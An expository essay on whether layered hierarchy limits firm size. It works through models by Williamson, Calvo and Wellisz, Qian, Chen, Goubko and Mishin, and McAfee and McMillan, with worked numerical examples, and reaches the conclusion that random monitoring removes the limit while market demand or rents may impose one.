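# Whether later hierarchy models restore a limit to firm size under random monitoring

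## Why hierarchy was thought to limit firm size, and why random monitoring removes the limit

The theory of the firm is the branch of economics that studies why companies exist, how they organise themselves and how large they can grow. Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why one big firm does not carry out all production, and Canbäck (1997) found the question still largely open in *Managerial Diseconomies of Scale*, a survey he updated in 2002. Wal-Mart, the largest American company in 1998, had 910,000 employees, and no American business at the time had more than ten levels of hierarchy. Canbäck argues that firms should be far larger if size carries no penalty.

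A common explanation for why firm size is limited is hierarchy itself. An owner has time to oversee only so many people, so a growing firm must put supervisors between the owner and the production workers, then supervisors over those supervisors. All employees at the same distance from the owner form a layer, and the number of direct subordinates per supervisor is the span of control. Instructions and checks become less effective with each layer, which economists call control loss. The intuition is that enough control loss must eventually make further growth unprofitable.

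The intuition that hierarchy limits firm size has been hard to prove. A 1967 model produced the limit by assuming control loss. A 1978 model derived the loss from employees' temptation to shirk, and the limit disappeared when employees could not tell when they were being watched. Economists have since been looking for an assumption that restores it. The question now also applies to AI, because developers use AI systems to judge the output of other AI systems, and those judges need checking too.

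### Williamson's model: a loss at every layer

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, took his motivation from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a chain, each person reproducing the previous person's version. After eighteen people had redrawn a picture of an owl, it was recognisably a cat. Bartlett's subjects were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes Williamson's argument at length.

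Williamson thought that a firm's chain of command works in a similar way. With each new layer, information from the shop floor is retold once more before it reaches the top executive. The executive also has more to follow, and one who is already fully occupied can keep up with the new parts of the firm only by giving up detail about the old ones. Instructions are distorted and lose detail in the same ways on their way down. Williamson held that this control loss would arise even if subordinates fully shared their superiors' aims, and that conflicting aims would make it worse.

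He measured control by a fraction *a*, the share of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. These fractions multiply down the hierarchy. If 90% of the top manager's instructions reach the middle manager intact, and 95% of those reach the worker, the worker receives 85.5% of the original instructions. Marris and Mueller challenged this in 1980 with a model in which effective monitoring keeps errors from building up, so an organisation can grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject their model, arguing that no amount of monitoring makes a copy more faithful than its original. That seems right for a message that travels only along the chain, but less obviously right when a manager can go to the shop floor and look.

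Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, sets out the simplest version of the model. Williamson counts the owner as layer 1. Every manager has *s* direct subordinates, so layer 2 has *s* people, layer 3 has *s*², and the bottom layer, number *n*, has *s*ⁿ⁻¹ production workers. Each layer passes on only the fraction *a*, which gives

output = (*as*)ⁿ⁻¹

Production workers earn a wage *w*₀, and each step up the hierarchy multiplies pay by a factor β greater than one. With a price *P* per unit of output, net of materials, the firm chooses *n* to maximise

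profit = *P*(*as*)ⁿ⁻¹ − *w*₀(*s*ⁿ − βⁿ)/(*s* − β)

The second term is the wage bill summed over all the layers. When *s* is well above β the βⁿ hardly matters, and dropping it gives the best number of layers:

*n* = 1 + [log(*w*₀/*P*) + log(*s*/(*s* − β)) + log(log *s* / log(*as*))] / log *a*

Dividing everything by the number of production workers makes it easier to see why this is finite. The wage bill per production worker, managers included, levels off at *w*₀*s*/(*s* − β) as the firm adds layers, because each layer is so much smaller than the one below. Revenue per production worker is *P* times *a*ⁿ⁻¹, which shrinks toward zero for any *a* below one and eventually falls below the wage bill. If *a* equals one, revenue per production worker stays constant, and a profitable firm earns more with every layer it adds.

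An invented example shows how sharply profit can fall when a firm adds too many layers. If *a* is 0.9, the span 5, the price 3, the production wage 1 and β 1.5, the wage bill per production worker settles at about 1.43. With seven layers, the firm has 15,625 production workers, each bringing in about 1.59, and total profit is about 2,600. With eight layers, revenue per worker is barely above cost and profit falls to about 500. With nine, the firm loses more than 53,000. If *a* rises to 0.95, the best number of layers jumps to fifteen, with some six billion production workers, which is still a finite size but one that no firm will ever reach.

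Goubko and Mishin (2008), in *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms*, describe a 1960 model by Martin Beckmann that counted only managers' wages as the cost of hierarchy. Beckmann found that these wages rise roughly in proportion to the size of the firm and so cannot limit it. Williamson got a limit by adding the fraction *a*, but he did not derive *a* or the wage factor β from anything more basic. He let *a* fall as the span widens, since a supervisor with more subordinates has less attention for each. Larger firms then have more layers and narrower spans, though Mookherjee suspects that this result depends on the formula Williamson chose.

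### Calvo and Wellisz: supervision as a game of chance

Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, were among the first to try to derive control loss from incentives. In Mookherjee's account of their model, all potential employees are identical. Each likes pay and dislikes effort, and chooses what fraction *e* of the week to work. A production worker brings in revenue *Pe*. A supervisor produces nothing directly and spends her working time checking her subordinates, with equal time for each.

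The monitoring probability *p* is the chance that the supervisor finds out how much a given subordinate worked. It rises with the supervisory time that each subordinate receives. When the supervisor does find out, she reports to the owner, who pays the subordinate only for the fraction worked, *we* instead of the full wage *w*. When she does not, the owner presumes a full week and pays *w*. A subordinate therefore chooses *e* to maximise

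*p*·u(*we*) + (1 − *p*)·u(*w*) − v(*e*)

where u is the value of pay and v the burden of effort. Slacking costs the employee something only in the first term, so a higher *p* brings out more work. The package as a whole must also be at least as good as the employee's outside option. The punishment is mild, since a shirker loses pay only for the time he did not work. Later models use a harsher rule, under which a shirker who is caught gets nothing and the firm pays just enough to make working worthwhile.

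Suppose the owner supervises production workers herself. She has one unit of time, so each of *N* workers receives 1/*N* of it. As she hires more, *p* falls and people work less. In the limit, their effort falls to zero, but she must still offer a positive wage to attract them. So a firm with a single layer of employees has a finite optimal number of workers. Control loss follows from the model without being assumed, and it grows with the span of control. The next question is whether it also accumulates from layer to layer.

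### The replication argument

The owner's best choices in that small firm are *N*, *e* and *w*, and *W* is the average pay per worker after wages are docked. Her profit is π₁ = *N*(*Pe* − *W*). The argument needs one condition, π₁ > *P*, which means that she earns more by supervising workers than by working full-time in production herself. If this holds, she can build a firm with any number of levels by repeating the arrangement between herself and her workers at each level.

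1. She hires the same *N* people on the same terms and sets them to supervise instead of produce. From where they stand nothing has changed. They face the same *p* and the same wage, so they take the job and work the fraction *e*.
2. Each of them supplies only *e* of a week of supervision, where the owner supplied a whole one. To keep *p* the same one layer down, each supervises *eN* people instead of *N*.
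3. Those subordinates also face the same *p* and the same wage, and they also work the fraction *e*. They can become supervisors of *eN* people each, and so on down.
4. To see what another layer is worth, take a firm with *M* people at the bottom. When they switch from production to supervision the firm loses revenue of *PeM*. It gains *eNM* new production workers, each of whom brings in *Pe* and costs *W*. The net change in profit is *eM*(π₁ − *P*).
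5. The condition makes this change positive. It also implies that *eN* is greater than one, so each new layer is larger than the one above it and adds more profit than the last. Total profit grows without bound.

In the step 4 expression, the switch moves *eM* units of working time from production, where a unit earns *P*, to supervision, where a unit earns π₁. If an hour of supervision is worth more than an hour of production for the owner, it is also worth more for every supervisor below her, because they all face the same terms. The owner's time never becomes a bottleneck, because she watches only the first *N* people.

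Invented figures again illustrate the growth. Let *P* be 100, *N* 10, *e* 0.8 and *W* 60. The small firm earns 10 × (80 − 60) = 200, more than the 100 the owner could earn by producing alone. Each supervisor oversees eight people.

| Layers of employees | Production workers | Supervisors | Revenue | Wages | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 800 | 600 | 200 |
| 2 | 80 | 10 | 6,400 | 5,400 | 1,000 |
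| 3 | 640 | 90 | 51,200 | 43,800 | 7,400 |
| 4 | 5,120 | 730 | 409,600 | 351,000 | 58,600 |

The wage bill per production worker levels off in both models, at about 69 in this one. Revenue per production worker keeps falling in Williamson's model as the hierarchy deepens, but here it stays at 80. Supervisors who idle away a fifth of the week raise the firm's costs, because it needs one for every eight subordinates instead of one for every ten, but their idling does not compound through the layers to reduce production workers' output.

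The result depends on this condition. If average pay were 72 instead of 60, the small firm would earn only 80, less than the owner could earn alone, and adding a second layer would turn that into a loss of 80. The argument also needs only one arrangement whose profit grows without limit, because the best arrangement must earn at least as much. The best arrangement need not pay every layer the same, and Calvo and Wellisz also use the model to explain why a firm would pay essentially identical people differently by rank.

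Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, who defend Williamson, dispute the result in a footnote. They write that it survives only through "brave additional assumptions" and that Camacho and White (1981), in *A Note on Loss of Control*, refuted it mathematically, but they do not explain where the error lies. Mookherjee's survey, written almost three decades after Camacho and White's note, presents the result as sound, and readers can check the steps above by hand. If there is a fault in the 1978 paper, it does not carry over to this version. The complaint about assumptions is fairer, though it applies to Williamson too.

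The replication argument covers only people who know what to do and would rather not do it. The model leaves out Williamson's retelling errors, which arise even when everyone is doing their best. The argument therefore shows that shirking need not limit firm size, however many layers of supervisors are as tempted to shirk as the workers, but it leaves open whether instructions would stay accurate in a firm of twenty layers.

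### When employees know they are being watched

Calvo and Wellisz also worked out a variant in which employees know in advance when their supervisor will check on them. They then work only while she is watching, so the fraction of the week they work equals the fraction for which she monitors them.

To get *N* production workers to work a fraction *e* of the week, the firm now needs *eN* units of supervisory time. Supervisors also work only while somebody watches them, so each layer needs *eN* units of supervision from the layer above. Adding layers does not reduce this requirement, and the owner at the top must personally supply at least *eN* units. She has only one unit, so if *e* must stay above some minimum, *N* cannot grow beyond a fixed number.

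Taken literally, this version implies that the owner would never hire anyone. If *eN* cannot exceed one, the whole workforce supplies no more labour than she could supply alone, and she would also have to pay wages. Calvo and Wellisz claim only that loss of control "may" limit firm size when employees know when the checks will come.

In the model, when a supervisor might check at any moment, one person working a fraction *e* of the week can keep several subordinates working the same fraction, because each responds to the chance of a check as well as to the check itself. An hour of supervision therefore produces more than an hour of work at the layer below, and this multiplication repeats at every layer. If checks are announced, an hour of supervision produces exactly one hour of work, and extra layers add nothing.

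### What the replication argument takes for granted

Step 1 works because a supervisor's position is identical to a worker's, and step 4 works because only the bottom layer produces. These two facts depend on several assumptions.

- Supervisors report honestly. Nobody takes a bribe to hide a subordinate's idle afternoon, and nobody invents a report to save the trouble of checking.
- A superior can check a supervisor's effort in the same way, and with the same odds, as a supervisor checks a production worker's. In practice it may be much harder to tell whether someone has been supervising properly than whether she has been making shoes.
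- A supervisor's effort affects output only through the people she supervises. Qian (1994), in *Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy*, changes this, so that effort at every layer directly affects output.
- Handling the reports costs nothing. The owner sets the pay of thousands of people from what their supervisors tell her, and none of it uses up her one unit of time. Mookherjee notes that the models in his survey leave the cost of processing information out of account.
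- The firm can sell any amount at the price *P* and hire any number of people at the same outside option.

Mookherjee's reservation about the model is its symmetry between workers and supervisors, though he adds that the result survives many variations that make the model more realistic. Unlike the other assumptions in the list, the last one concerns the markets around the firm, and dropping it will stop any firm from growing, however well supervision works.

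### Three different claims about size

Economists make three similar-sounding claims about firm size. A model has a finite optimal size if total profit peaks at some number of layers even when the firm can sell and hire as much as it likes, as in Williamson's model whenever *a* is below one. A model has no limit if profit keeps rising with every layer under those same conditions, as in Calvo and Wellisz's model with random monitoring. A firm's size may also be fixed from outside, because customers will buy only so much at a profitable price or lenders will provide only so much capital.

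Even if hierarchy sets no limit on firm size, the market can, so an unlimited result does not imply that one company will take over the economy. In the invented firm above, each production worker brings in 80 and costs about 69, so if the price falls by about a seventh as the firm expands, the margin disappears and growth stops, even though supervision works as well as before. Goubko and Mishin separate the two effects in their model. They assume that revenue from each product flattens as output rises, to represent a narrow market, and then ask whether management costs stop growth as the firm moves to products that need more workers. Whether they do depends on the model's parameters. Growth has a limit if control gets worse toward the top of the hierarchy and may have none otherwise, and Goubko and Mishin consider both cases realistic.

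The claims also imply different responses to rising demand. If firms are already at a finite optimal size, extra demand should bring in new firms. If demand is what limits their size, existing firms should grow. Canbäck cites the economist Robert Lucas's observation that firms meet most changes in demand by changing size, and that few of these changes bring entry or exit. That fits the second claim better. Canbäck concludes that most firms operate on a long flat stretch of the cost curve, with rising costs somewhere beyond it. The evidence therefore suggests that most firms are not up against an organisational limit, though it does not rule one out.

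*The Headless Firm* (2026), a paper on how AI changes the boundaries of companies, blurs the first two claims. It presents Calvo and Wellisz as refining Williamson by suggesting that control loss may be lower than he supposed if employees cannot predict when someone will check on them. In Williamson's model, lower control loss makes the firm's best size larger, as in the step from 0.9 to 0.95, but the firm still has a best size. Calvo and Wellisz show that with random monitoring it has none.

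## Wages that deter shirking, and wages that rise with rank

In Calvo and Wellisz's model, a caught shirker loses pay only for the idle hours, but in many later models he loses his whole wage. Thin supervision then becomes expensive, because an employee who will probably get away with shirking must be paid more so that he has enough to lose. Large firms also pay managers more than workers, so each new layer adds better-paid people. Neither cost restores a finite optimal size, at least at the pay differences that firms seem to have.

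### The incentive wage

Suppose a full week's work costs an employee *c* in effort, measured in money, and shirking costs nothing. The supervisor detects a shirker with probability *p*. An employee who works gets *w* − *c* for certain. One who shirks keeps *w* with probability 1 − *p* and otherwise gets nothing. Working is at least as good as shirking when

*w* − *c* ≥ (1 − *p*)*w*, which simplifies to *w* ≥ *c*/*p*

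The lowest wage that meets this condition is the incentive wage. If a supervisor divides her time equally among *s* people, and the chance of detecting a shirker equals the share of her time each person gets, then *p* is 1/*s* and the wage is *sc*. Mookherjee gives this formula in his account of Qian's 1994 model. With a span of 5, a shirker has a one-in-five chance of losing the wage, so the wage must be five times the cost of effort.

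The employee gains *w* − *c*, or (*s* − 1)*c*. This gain is a rent, meaning pay above what is needed to cover the effort and the outside option (here, zero). The employee would accept a lower wage, but it would make shirking worthwhile. The firm has to pay this rent because its harshest penalty for shirking is to withhold the wage. If the firm could impose a large enough fine, it could pay less.

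In Acemoglu and Newman's *The Labor Market and Corporate Structure* (2002), an employee deciding whether to shirk weighs the wage at risk, the payoff after dismissal and the chance of detection. The formula above sets the payoff after dismissal to zero. If a dismissed employee can earn *u* elsewhere, the same steps give a wage of *u* + *sc*. The rent over the outside option is still (*s* − 1)*c*.

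### All-or-nothing effort

In the simplest case, an employee either works fully or doesn't work at all. The firm then wants everyone to work, since an idle production worker makes nothing and an idle supervisor deters nobody from shirking. If every supervisor has the same span, employees of all ranks earn *sc*.

For each production worker the firm needs 1/*s* of a supervisor, 1/*s*² of a supervisor's supervisor, and so on. Including the production worker, this adds up to at most *s*/(*s* − 1) employees. Multiplying by the wage gives the wage bill per production worker in a very tall firm:

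*sc* × *s*/(*s* − 1) = *cs*²/(*s* − 1)

That comes to a ceiling of 4*c* at a span of 2, 4.5*c* at a span of 3 and 11.1*c* at a span of 10. At a span of 2, the wage bill per production worker is 2*c* with one layer of employees, 3*c* with two and 3.5*c* with three, and it always stays below 4*c*. Each production worker brings in *P* however tall the firm is, so if *P* is above the ceiling, every production worker is profitable at any height and total profit keeps rising as the firm grows. Incentive wages alone therefore do not limit firm size. Mookherjee reaches the same conclusion about Qian's model when effort is all or nothing.

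The replication argument requires that the owner earn more by supervising one layer of workers than by producing alone. With *N* workers she earns *N*(*P* − *Nc*), which is highest at *N* = *P*/2*c*, where she earns *P*²/4*c*. This exceeds the *P* she would earn alone exactly when *P* is above 4*c*. So, if we ignore that *N* must be a whole number, 4*c* is both the lowest of the ceilings and the price at which hiring anyone becomes worthwhile. Below it the owner should work alone, and above it the firm has no best size, so no price makes three layers, for example, the best choice.

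A span of 2 looks low, since Goubko and Mishin put most real spans between 4 and 10. Outside pay probably accounts for much of the difference, because a supervisor must earn at least what she could get elsewhere, which makes small teams costly. With outside pay *u*, the ceiling rises but remains finite, at (*u* + *sc*)*s*/(*s* − 1), and the cheapest span is 1 + √(1 + *u*/*c*). If outside pay is 15 times the cost of effort, the cheapest span is 5 and the ceiling is 25*c*. Spans of 4 to 10 correspond to outside pay of 8 to 80 times the cost of effort.

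The result also holds under other assumptions about detection. Chen and Suen (2017), in *The Comparative Statics of Optimal Hierarchies*, let the chance of detection fall with the span in a more general way, so wages may rise faster than the span. A firm with the same span at every layer still pays the same wage at every layer, and the sum above still converges.

### Pay that rises by a fixed ratio

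Real firms do not pay everyone the same. Williamson assumed that pay rises by a factor β with each step up, and his version makes it easy to see how much of a rise it would take to limit the firm. Each layer has 1/*s* as many people as the one below, and each person earns β times as much. As a multiple of the production workers' wages, the total wage bill is

1 + β/*s* + (β/*s*)² + (β/*s*)³ + …

with one term for each layer. This is a geometric series, and everything depends on whether β is smaller than the span.

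If β is smaller than *s*, each layer costs less than the one below it, and the wage bill per production worker levels off at *s*/(*s* − β) times the production wage, as it does in Williamson's model. If β equals *s*, every layer costs the same, so each added layer raises the wage bill per production worker by a full production wage, and the bill eventually exceeds the price. With a span of 5, a production wage of 1 and a price of 3 (invented figures), profit is 10 with one layer, 25 with two and zero with three. If β is larger than *s*, the upper layers cost more than the lower ones and growth stops sooner.

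So rising pay can limit firm size, but only if pay multiplies by at least the span at every step. With a span of 5 and five layers of employees, the highest-paid managers would have to earn 625 times as much as production workers. Beckmann's 1960 result, that administrative costs rise roughly in line with firm size, fits this. According to Goubko and Mishin, he assumed a minimum span and a maximum pay gap between neighbouring layers. Those two restrictions keep β/*s* below one.

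Goubko and Mishin cite empirical work in which a manager's pay grows with the size of the unit she controls, with an exponent (the elasticity) of between 0.2 and 0.4. Doubling the unit's size then raises her pay by 15% to 32%. Each step up the hierarchy multiplies the unit's size by *s*, so β is *s* raised to the elasticity. With a span of 5 and an elasticity of 0.3, β is 1.62 and the total wage bill is 1.48 times the bottom layer's.

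The rest of their range gives similar numbers. A span of 10 with an elasticity of 0.2 gives a multiple of 1.19, and a span of 4 with an elasticity of 0.4 gives 1.77. At the higher multiple, the managers in an endlessly tall hierarchy cost 77% of what the production workers cost. Pay alone would limit the firm only if the elasticity reached 1, so that the head of a unit twice as large earned twice as much. Nothing in the range suggests a limit, although the estimates come from existing firms and pay might behave differently in a firm with thirty layers.

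### Goubko and Mishin's condition for a limit

Goubko and Mishin's own model leads to the same test, but its managers earn no rent, because monitoring is perfect and pay just covers the burden of the job. That burden depends on λ, which measures how fast a manager's workload grows with the size of the units under her, and ε, which measures how fast the burden grows with the workload. The firm has a best size if a combination of λ, ε and a third parameter, for the manager's effort, is greater than one. Goubko and Mishin call for better estimates of these parameters.

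The third parameter drops out when the condition is written in full, leaving λε > 1. Toward its end, the paper gives the relevant values as 0.05 to 0.25 for λ and 1.15 to 1.60 for ε, so the product is at most 0.4, well below 1. These values of ε are inconsistent with the paper's earlier definition, which puts ε between 0 and 1. The condition for a limit would also fail under that definition, because λ is defined as lying between 0 and 1 too, and the product of two such numbers cannot exceed 1.

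The same combination of parameters is also the exponent that links pay to unit size in their model. Under their condition, therefore, the firm has a limit if pay rises more than in proportion to unit size, which is essentially the threshold in the geometric series. They had already cited 0.2 to 0.4 as the observed exponent, so on their own evidence the condition for a limit is not met, although they say only that there "may be no limit" in that case.

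### Why pay rises with rank

In the replication argument, every layer earns the same wage. But Calvo and Wellisz found that a firm can do better by paying identical people differently by rank, and the incentive wage explains why.

Suppose the price is 8*c*, a figure invented to give whole numbers. An owner who supervises production workers directly makes the most profit, 16*c*, by hiring four of them at 4*c* each. A week of supervision is therefore worth 16*c*, twice as much as a week of production. If she puts supervisors between herself and the workers, each person she watches is worth 16*c*, so she hires eight instead of four. Each gets an eighth of her attention and needs a wage of 8*c*. With a third layer, a week of each direct subordinate's time is worth 64*c*, and she hires 32 of them at 32*c* each.

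| Layers of employees | Managers | Supervisors | Production workers | Total wages | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | 4 at 4*c* | 16*c* | 16*c* |
| 2 | none | 8 at 8*c* | 32 at 4*c* | 192*c* | 64*c* |
| 3 | 32 at 32*c* | 256 at 8*c* | 1,024 at 4*c* | 7,168*c* | 1,024*c* |

Everyone in the table has the same ability and the same cost of effort. The managers earn eight times as much as the production workers because the owner's time is the scarcest resource in the firm, so she spreads it most thinly and compensates with higher pay. The gap depends heavily on the price. At 4.4*c* the three wages would be about 2.9*c*, 2.4*c* and 2.2*c*. At either price, pay rises at each step by half the span, so each layer's wages add up to half those of the layer below. The total wage bill therefore stays below twice the bottom layer's, and the pay differences the model generates do not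 limit the firm's size.

Calvo and Wellisz (1979), in *Hierarchy, Ability, and Income Distribution*, extended the idea to employees who differ in ability. The firm puts abler people in higher ranks and also pays them more per unit of effective labour, so pay rises with rank by more than ability accounts for. Calvo and Wellisz argue that this helps to explain why incomes are so skewed and why pay differs between layers by more than skill or the difficulty of the work would suggest. Qian also finds that pay rises with rank.

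The 1979 paper also shows that, up to a point, a minimum wage for production workers increases their number and quality, and reduces the number, quality and pay of supervisors. This result fits the incentive wage. A likely reason is that a production worker with more to lose needs less watching, so a firm that must pay the higher wage can assign more workers to each supervisor.

Manove, in *Job Responsibility, Pay and Promotion*, gives a different reason for paying identical people differently. In his example, two employees each watch a control panel and throw a switch if a red light comes on. A lapse by the first causes a nuclear meltdown, and a lapse by the second burns a dozen hamburgers. The employer cannot observe how attentive they are, but sees failures and dismisses an employee who fails. Manove shows that the best wage rises with the loss from a failure, even though both jobs require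 the same skill and action. The higher wage more than compensates the employee for the extra effort.

In Manove's model, pay rises with rank because a manager's lapse affects everyone under her, but in the following case it does not rise fast enough to limit the firm. Suppose that halving the rate of failures takes twice the effort, and that the loss from a failure is proportional to the number of people under the manager. Manove does not calculate this case, but his equations imply an elasticity of pay to unit size of between one half and two thirds, which is higher than the empirical estimates but still below 1. With a span of 5 and an elasticity of two thirds, the total wage bill approaches about 2.4 times the bottom layer's as the firm adds layers.

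Manove also finds that promotion offsets part of the cost of high pay at the top. A well-paid senior job motivates its holder and also the people below who hope to get it, so the employer can pay those people less. This is why an employer in his model would pay different wages for identical jobs and promote people from the lower-paid job to the higher-paid one. In the geometric series, each layer's pay motivates only that layer, so if anything the series overstates the cost of paying more at higher ranks.

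### When a firm adds a layer, and what stops it

The models so far take the number of layers as given and examine the effect of increasing it. Chen (2014), in *Management Quality, Firm Organization and International Trade*, works out when a firm would choose to add a layer. The paper is a working version of Chen (2017), *Management Quality and Firm Hierarchy in Industry Equilibrium*. Effort is all or nothing, as above, and the incentive wage is *ksc*. The factor *k* stands for poor management, such as vague performance standards or labour laws that make it hard to dismiss anyone. The higher *k* is, the less likely a shirker is to lose the job. Firms can choose a different span at each layer, but each firm has only one owner.

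While a firm keeps the same number of layers, it can grow only by widening its spans. Everyone is then less likely to be caught shirking, so everyone's pay must rise, and it rises fastest near the top. As the firm grows, each extra unit of output therefore costs more. Adding a layer narrows the spans and lowers pay at the existing layers, but the firm must also pay the new layer. Chen likens this to an investment with a fixed cost that lowers marginal cost. Adding a layer is worthwhile only once output is large enough.

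Chen proves that marginal cost drops whenever the firm adds a layer but does not list the sizes of the drops, which follow from the cost formula. Output below is in units of one production worker's work, and costs are in multiples of *kc*.

| Change in layers | Output at the change | Average cost | Marginal cost before | Marginal cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 2.6 | 2.60 | 5.20 | 3.46 |
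| 2 to 3 | 5.3 | 3.30 | 4.41 | 3.78 |
| 3 to 4 | 10.8 | 3.65 | 4.17 | 3.90 |

Marginal cost swings around 4*kc* by smaller and smaller amounts, while average cost rises toward 4*kc* and never passes it. The 4*c* ceiling reappears here for a firm that picks the best span at every layer. Tall firms have spans close to 2 and nearly constant costs.

Chen's firms stop growing because of demand. Each firm sells its own variety of a product and must cut its price to sell more, so the revenue from an extra unit falls until it equals a marginal cost of about 4*kc*. If the firm could sell any amount at a fixed price above 4*kc*, it would grow without limit. Chen calls determining firm size a central obstacle for this kind of theory and presents the market setting as the solution. That setting does give every firm a definite size, but the limit comes from the market rather than the hierarchy.

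Cost per unit can even fall as the hierarchy grows, because the firm spreads its fixed cost over more units. For a firm with *n* layers and spans of exactly 2, cost per unit is 4*kc* + (*F* − 4*kc*)/2ⁿ, where *F* is the fixed cost. If *F* is greater than 4*kc*, as in Chen's estimates from American census data, cost per unit falls with every layer. If *F* is smaller, cost per unit rises with each layer towards a limit of 4*kc*.

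Better supervision still makes firms larger. In Chen's fitted model, a 22% improvement in management quality raises average employment by 72%. The improvement lowers all firms' costs, but it helps firms with more layers most, and the increased competition drives out the smallest firms. In the 2017 version, Chen reports that these effects disappear if all firms have the same number of layers. So the quality of monitoring can strongly affect firm size without setting an upper limit on it.

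### How well the pay predictions hold up

Several of Chen's predictions match data on French firms that Caliendo, Monte and Rossi-Hansberg collected. Larger firms have more layers. Pay rises when a firm grows without adding a layer, and falls at the existing layers when it adds one. Chen and Suen add that a firm should respond to a small change in its circumstances by adding or dropping only one layer, and most of the French firms that reorganised changed by one. As the theory also predicts, when a firm removes a layer, pay at the remaining layers goes up, but people still earn less than their direct supervisors did before.

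The match is limited evidence for the incentive wage, because a rival theory, in which managers solve problems that their subordinates cannot, also predicts that spans and pay fall when a firm adds a layer. Chen regards the results on relative pay as distinctive to the incentive-wage model. In that model, pay gaps between layers widen while a firm grows without reorganising and narrow when it adds a layer. The French data agree with both predictions.

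The size of the pay gaps is more of a problem. Chen's formulas imply that pay rises with rank only if output exceeds 2ⁿ, where *n* is the number of layers, and a firm that has just added a layer may produce less than that. Just before a firm goes from two layers to three, supervisors earn 2.43*kc* and production workers 2.20*kc*. Just after, production workers earn 1.89*kc*, supervisors 1.78*kc* and the new managers above them 1.59*kc*. A firm in which people take a pay cut to be promoted would have trouble filling its top jobs, so something besides thin supervision must be raising pay at the top, and the obvious candidates are ability and the size of the stakes.

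## Limited liability and the rents it creates at each layer

The incentive wage assumes that a firm can withhold a shirker's pay but cannot also fine him. Economists call this floor on pay limited liability. (In company law, the phrase refers to the protection of shareholders.) The floor raises wages and also stops an owner from recovering what her managers earn when they hire other people on her behalf. Those earnings can give the firm a best size, which higher wages alone do not, but only under certain conditions.

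### Fines beyond the wage

Suppose the firm can fine a caught shirker an amount *F* on top of withholding his wage. The fine lowers the incentive wage by its full amount, so working is at least as good as shirking when

*w* ≥ *c*/*p* − *F*

If effort costs 1 and the firm catches 2% of shirkers, the wage must be 50 without a fine and only 10 with a fine of 40. A fine of 49 lowers the wage to 1, the least anyone would accept for the effort. The threat costs the firm nothing, since everyone works and nobody pays the fine.

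Without a cap on fines, the owner would not need supervisors. If she divides her time among *N* workers, she catches a shirker with probability 1/*N*, and a fine of (*N* − 1)*c* is enough to make everyone work for a wage of *c*. Her profit, *N*(*P* − *c*), grows with each hire, and the firm never has more than one layer of employees. The cap therefore helps explain why spans are finite and why supervisors exist.

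Limited liability does not explain why the firm should be finite. If the largest possible fine is 4*c*, the cheapest arrangement is a span of 5 at a wage of *c*. The wage bill per production worker in a very tall firm is then 1.25*c*, compared with 4*c* when the firm can only withhold pay. With a maximum fine of 40*c*, the cheapest span is 41 and the bill is 1.025*c*. In each case, a firm that sells above its cost ceiling earns more with every layer it adds. A lower cap on fines narrows the spans and raises the price at which hiring is worthwhile, but the replication argument still holds.

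Real firms could not use fines this large. Few employees could pay them, and if supervisors sometimes accuse the wrong person, an honest employee would want extra pay for the risk of being fined.

### Managers who hire for the owner

In Calvo and Wellisz's model, supervisors watch people and report on them, and the owner sets everyone's pay. Mookherjee (2006), in *Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives*, points out that these supervisors have no authority to contract with the people they supervise. Managers in large firms often have that authority. They hire, negotiate pay and buy supplies, and they know things about the people below them that the owner does not. A manager with that authority can gain by paying less than the owner would want.

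Suppose a single job is worth 1 to the owner and costs the worker some amount between 0 and 1. Every amount is equally likely, and only the worker knows the actual one. If the owner offers a price *x*, the worker accepts whenever his cost is below *x*, which happens with probability *x*. If he accepts, the owner keeps 1 − *x*. Her expected profit is *x*(1 − *x*), which is highest at *x* = 0.5, where it equals 0.25.

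If there is a manager between them who knows no more about the worker's cost than the owner does, the owner promises him *b* if the job gets done, and he offers the worker *x*. His expected profit is *x*(*b* − *x*), so he offers half of what he was promised. The owner gets the job done with probability *b*/2 and keeps 1 − *b*. Her best promise is 0.5, so the manager offers the worker 0.25 and the owner earns 0.125. With a second manager, each manager offers half of what he was promised, so the last one offers the worker 0.125 and the owner earns 0.0625.

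Adding one manager to the chain reduces the owner's earnings by 0.125, but the manager gains only half of that, 0.0625. The worker's expected gain also falls, from 0.125 to about 0.031. There is less to divide because the job now gets done a quarter of the time instead of half the time. Economists call this double marginalization, in which each link in the chain takes a margin without counting the losses this causes the others.

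A loss of half per layer need not limit the firm, because an extra layer also multiplies the number of workers. The table uses a span of 5 and the same kind of contract for every job. The last column adds an invented cost of 0.05 for each workplace, which the owner pays whether or not the worker takes the job.

| Layers of managers | Workers | Owner's profit per job | Total profit | Total after workplace costs |
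|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.250 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 25 | 0.125 | 3.13 | 1.88 |
| 2 | 125 | 0.063 | 7.81 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 625 | 0.031 | 19.53 | −11.72 |

Without the workplace cost, total profit grows with each added layer at any span above 2, even though profit per job keeps falling. With that cost, the most profitable firm has one layer of managers. Williamson's model works the same way, because revenue per production worker shrinks with each layer while the cost per worker does not. Stacked margins explain the shrinking, but the constant cost has to come from something else.

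### McAfee and McMillan's limit

McAfee and McMillan (1990), in *Organizational Diseconomies of Scale*, built a theory of firm size on this kind of loss. The owner knows less than her managers about what the firm can do, so they can earn rents from their information. She can take back part of the rent by paying an agent less than the full value of what he adds, but then he produces too little. The inefficiency depends on the elasticity of demand and the length of the hierarchy, and McAfee and McMillan conclude that the cost of running the hierarchy limits the size of the firm.

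In the published version, which has the same title, McAfee and McMillan (1995) say the cost grows with the distance between the person who has the information and the person who decides. They also argue that hierarchies need rents to function, so a firm with a long hierarchy may not survive in a competitive industry.

The example shows how competition could do this. Let *v* be the value of a finished job, which was 1 above, and let each workplace cost 0.1. An owner who deals directly with workers earns *v*²/4 per job before workplace costs. If new firms keep entering until these earnings just cover the workplace cost, *v* falls to about 0.63. A firm with one manager between the owner and the workers then earns half as much per job, 0.05, and loses money on every workplace. The longer hierarchy fails here because competition from shorter ones lowers the price.

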